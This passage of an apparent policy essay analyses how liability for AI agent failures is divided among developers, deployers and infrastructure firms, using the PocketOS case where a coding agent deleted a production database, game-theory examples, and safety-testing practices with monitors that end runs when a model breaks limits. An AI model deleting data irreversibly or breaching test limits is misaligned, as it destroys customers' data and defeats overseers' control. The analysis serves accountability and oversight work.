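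Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, points out that the deletion request carried valid credentials and that the system treated it like any other. That design made sense when a valid credential nearly always meant that a person wanted the deletion. Railway already delayed some deletions so that customers could change their minds, but not those requested this way. PocketOS seems to have relied on Railway to prevent an irreversible mistake, and Railway relied on PocketOS to guard its credentials.

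Tom's Hardware wrote that Railway appeared "to admit some culpability". Within days, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to such requests. This was probably the cheapest precaution available to the four companies, and it protects every customer against hasty people as well as faulty agents. Railway was therefore the company best placed to prevent the loss, but it was neither the model's developer nor the deployer, which is a problem for any rule that divides authority between those two.

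PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that "an AI coding agent" had deleted the database. Medsker and Virmani would object that this wording hides the people who set the permissions, though Crane went on to analyse what went wrong. The wording made little difference to the car rental businesses, because they were PocketOS's customers and PocketOS had to answer to them first, even if one of its suppliers was mostly at fault.

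### Why each side leaves the precaution to the other

Carelessness may explain some of this, but two careful companies could also end up relying on each other, because that can be the cheapest choice for each.

Suppose a harm would cost 100 and has a 50% chance of happening, so the expected loss is 50. The developer could cut the chance by 20 percentage points with better tests, and the bank could cut it by another 20 with a better approval gate. Each precaution costs 12 and saves 20, so both are worth taking. If both companies act, the expected loss falls to 10 and they spend 24 on precautions, for a total of 34.

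Now suppose they agree to split any loss evenly. A precaution still reduces the expected loss by 20, but the company that pays for it saves only half of that, or 10. It would spend 12 to save 10, so neither company acts and the total stays at 50.

Splitting the loss unevenly doesn't solve the problem. A company will pay 12 to save 20 only if it bears more than 60% of the loss (12 ÷ 20), and two companies can't both bear more than 60%.

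The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). If the members of a team divide exactly what the team earns, and each member's effort is hidden, no division will get everyone to work as hard as they should. Each member would have to receive the full value of their own extra effort, but the shares can add up to only 100%. One of Holmström's solutions is to bring in an outsider who can take money from the team. Here, a regulator could make each company pay the full 100, and the state would keep the surplus. Both companies would then act, because each would save 20 by spending 12.

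Another solution is to make whoever omitted the precaution pay the whole loss. If the bank acts and the developer doesn't, the developer faces a 30% chance of paying 100, or 30 on average. If both act, the developer pays 12 plus at most half of the remaining expected loss of 10, for a total of at most 17. If the bank doesn't act, the developer can pay 12 and leave the bank to bear the loss, or do nothing and share the loss at an average cost of 25. Acting is cheaper for the developer whatever the bank does, and the same is true for the bank.

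| Who pays for the loss | Developer acts | Bank acts | Expected loss plus precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half each | No | No | 50 |
| Developer 70%, bank 30% | Yes | No | 42 |
| Each pays the full amount | Yes | Yes | 34 |
| Whoever omitted the precaution | Yes | Yes | 34 |

The fault rule works because it uses information about who did what, which is unavailable in Holmström's model of teams. Investigators don't need to prove every omission. If the companies split the loss evenly when an omission can't be proved, then with these figures both will still act as long as the chance of proof is more than about 13%. Good agent records could therefore help even if they don't always show who failed to act.

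Contracts can undo the benefit. In the earlier leak example, the system builder's contract capped its liability at 5% of the loss. If the developer had the same cap here, omitting the precaution would cost it 30% of 5, or 1.5 on average, so it would not spend 12 to avoid that, however good the evidence against it.

The figures are invented, and they assume that the effects of the two precautions add up. If the bank's approval gate already caught most of what the developer's tests would prevent, the tests might cut the chance by only 8 points. They would then cost more than they saved, and only one company should act. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) gives the usual advice for such cases, which is to put the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. In the PocketOS case, that was probably Railway.

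### Safety rules for one side or both

Regulators can also require precautions directly instead of relying on companies' fear of paying damages. Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari examine this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). In their model, a regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for the developer of an AI model, the specialist that adapts it for a particular market, or both. The developer then decides how much to invest in the model's safety and performance. The specialist improves it further and sells it, and the two share the revenue.

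They find that a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the product less safe than no standard at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without any rule the developer would supply 6 units of safety and the specialist 2, for a total of 8. A regulator then bars the specialist from selling a product with fewer than 7 units. The developer can now cut its contribution to 3, knowing that the specialist has to add 4 to reach the minimum. The product ends up with 7 units instead of 8, and the developer saves money.

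Standards that bind both companies can leave both better off, because each can invest without worrying that the other will take advantage. If the bank and its developer split losses and do nothing, each expects to lose 25. If a rule required both to act, each would pay 12 for its precaution and 5 for its half of the remaining loss, a total of 17. Each would be better off by 8, though neither would take the precaution on its own.

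This theoretical result has no supporting data and assumes that a regulator can measure safety and punish every breach. It should still worry governments that put most of the burden on the businesses using AI. British and New Zealand guidance comes closest to doing this, though making a business responsible for its agent differs from setting a weak minimum standard. The European Union puts most of the burden on developers until its postponed duties for deployers begin.

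### Four remedies

**Written handovers.** After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
- Someone confirms that the task has a solution within its limits.
- The prompt states what the model may and may not touch, in the form of instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may be false.
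- A monitor that knows these limits watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model breaks them.

Nearly every item on the list corresponds to something that went wrong at Irregular or AISI. This makes the list credible, but also means it is best at preventing repeats of those failures. Anthropic thinks its own tests probably still have gaps. The practices don't apply to ordinary customers, whose models keep their filters, although Anthropic is preparing similar practices for organisations that use Mythos 5.

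A handover between a bank and its suppliers would need to name people as well as precautions. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that writers on accountability often call for human oversight without specifying which human reviews the system, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule it. If a bank's contract requires only "appropriate oversight", both sides can sign it and still rely on the other to provide it. It would be much better to record that the system builder tests the approval gate each month, that a particular manager at the bank receives the results, and that the arrangement lapses when the model changes. Such documents deal well with mutual reliance but do little about faults that nobody has discovered.

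The best argument for incident reports in both directions between developers and deployers comes from July, when Anthropic found months-old break-ins only because OpenAI had published an account of its own. A more private exchange followed the AISI incident. Järviniemi and colleagues describe terms under which a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. The two organisations compared findings but published separate conclusions. METR is to review the incident independently.

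A bank and a developer could copy this arrangement, but unlike them, AISI and Anthropic both exist partly to study such failures. A bank that reports its agent's mistake gives evidence to a developer it may later want to sue, and perhaps to the bank's own regulator. Harsher penalties increase the incentive to hide mistakes. If the developer and the bank each had to pay the full 100, they would together save 200 by keeping a harm secret.

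Aviation has a partial answer in a confidential system run by NASA, where pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator usually does not penalize them. A similar system for AI could spare developers and deployers fines for honest mistakes while still letting victims claim compensation. It would also need to protect individual employees, since the person who made the mistake is often the first to know about it.

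An insurer can pay victims quickly and argue about fault afterwards. It can also demand precautions. Suppose one insurer covered both the developer and the bank in the example. If both took precautions, at a total cost of 24, the insurer's expected payments would fall from 50 to 10, so it could offer them a joint discount of up to 40 for doing so.

If each company had its own insurer and each insurer covered half the loss, the developer's precaution would save its insurer only 10, and the developer would again have no reason to spend 12 on it. Insurance therefore helps most when one policy covers the whole chain, which is hard to arrange among companies that buy from many suppliers. If an insurer didn't check its customers' precautions, they would become more careless because the insurer would pay for their mistakes. Insurers also dislike losses that occur together, and a flaw in a popular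 model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

Under joint liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of the companies responsible, and that company must then recover what it can from the others. This would help a client who can't tell whether the bank, the system builder or the developer caused a leak, or who finds that one of them has gone bankrupt. The companies, rather than the client, would have to work out who was at fault, and they have the records and lawyers to do it.

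Joint liability alone doesn't make the companies more careful. If they split the loss evenly afterwards, each would again be spending 12 to save 10. They have a reason to act only if the company at fault has to reimburse the others in full, which requires evidence of what each company failed to do. A liability cap in the contract between them would remove that reason.
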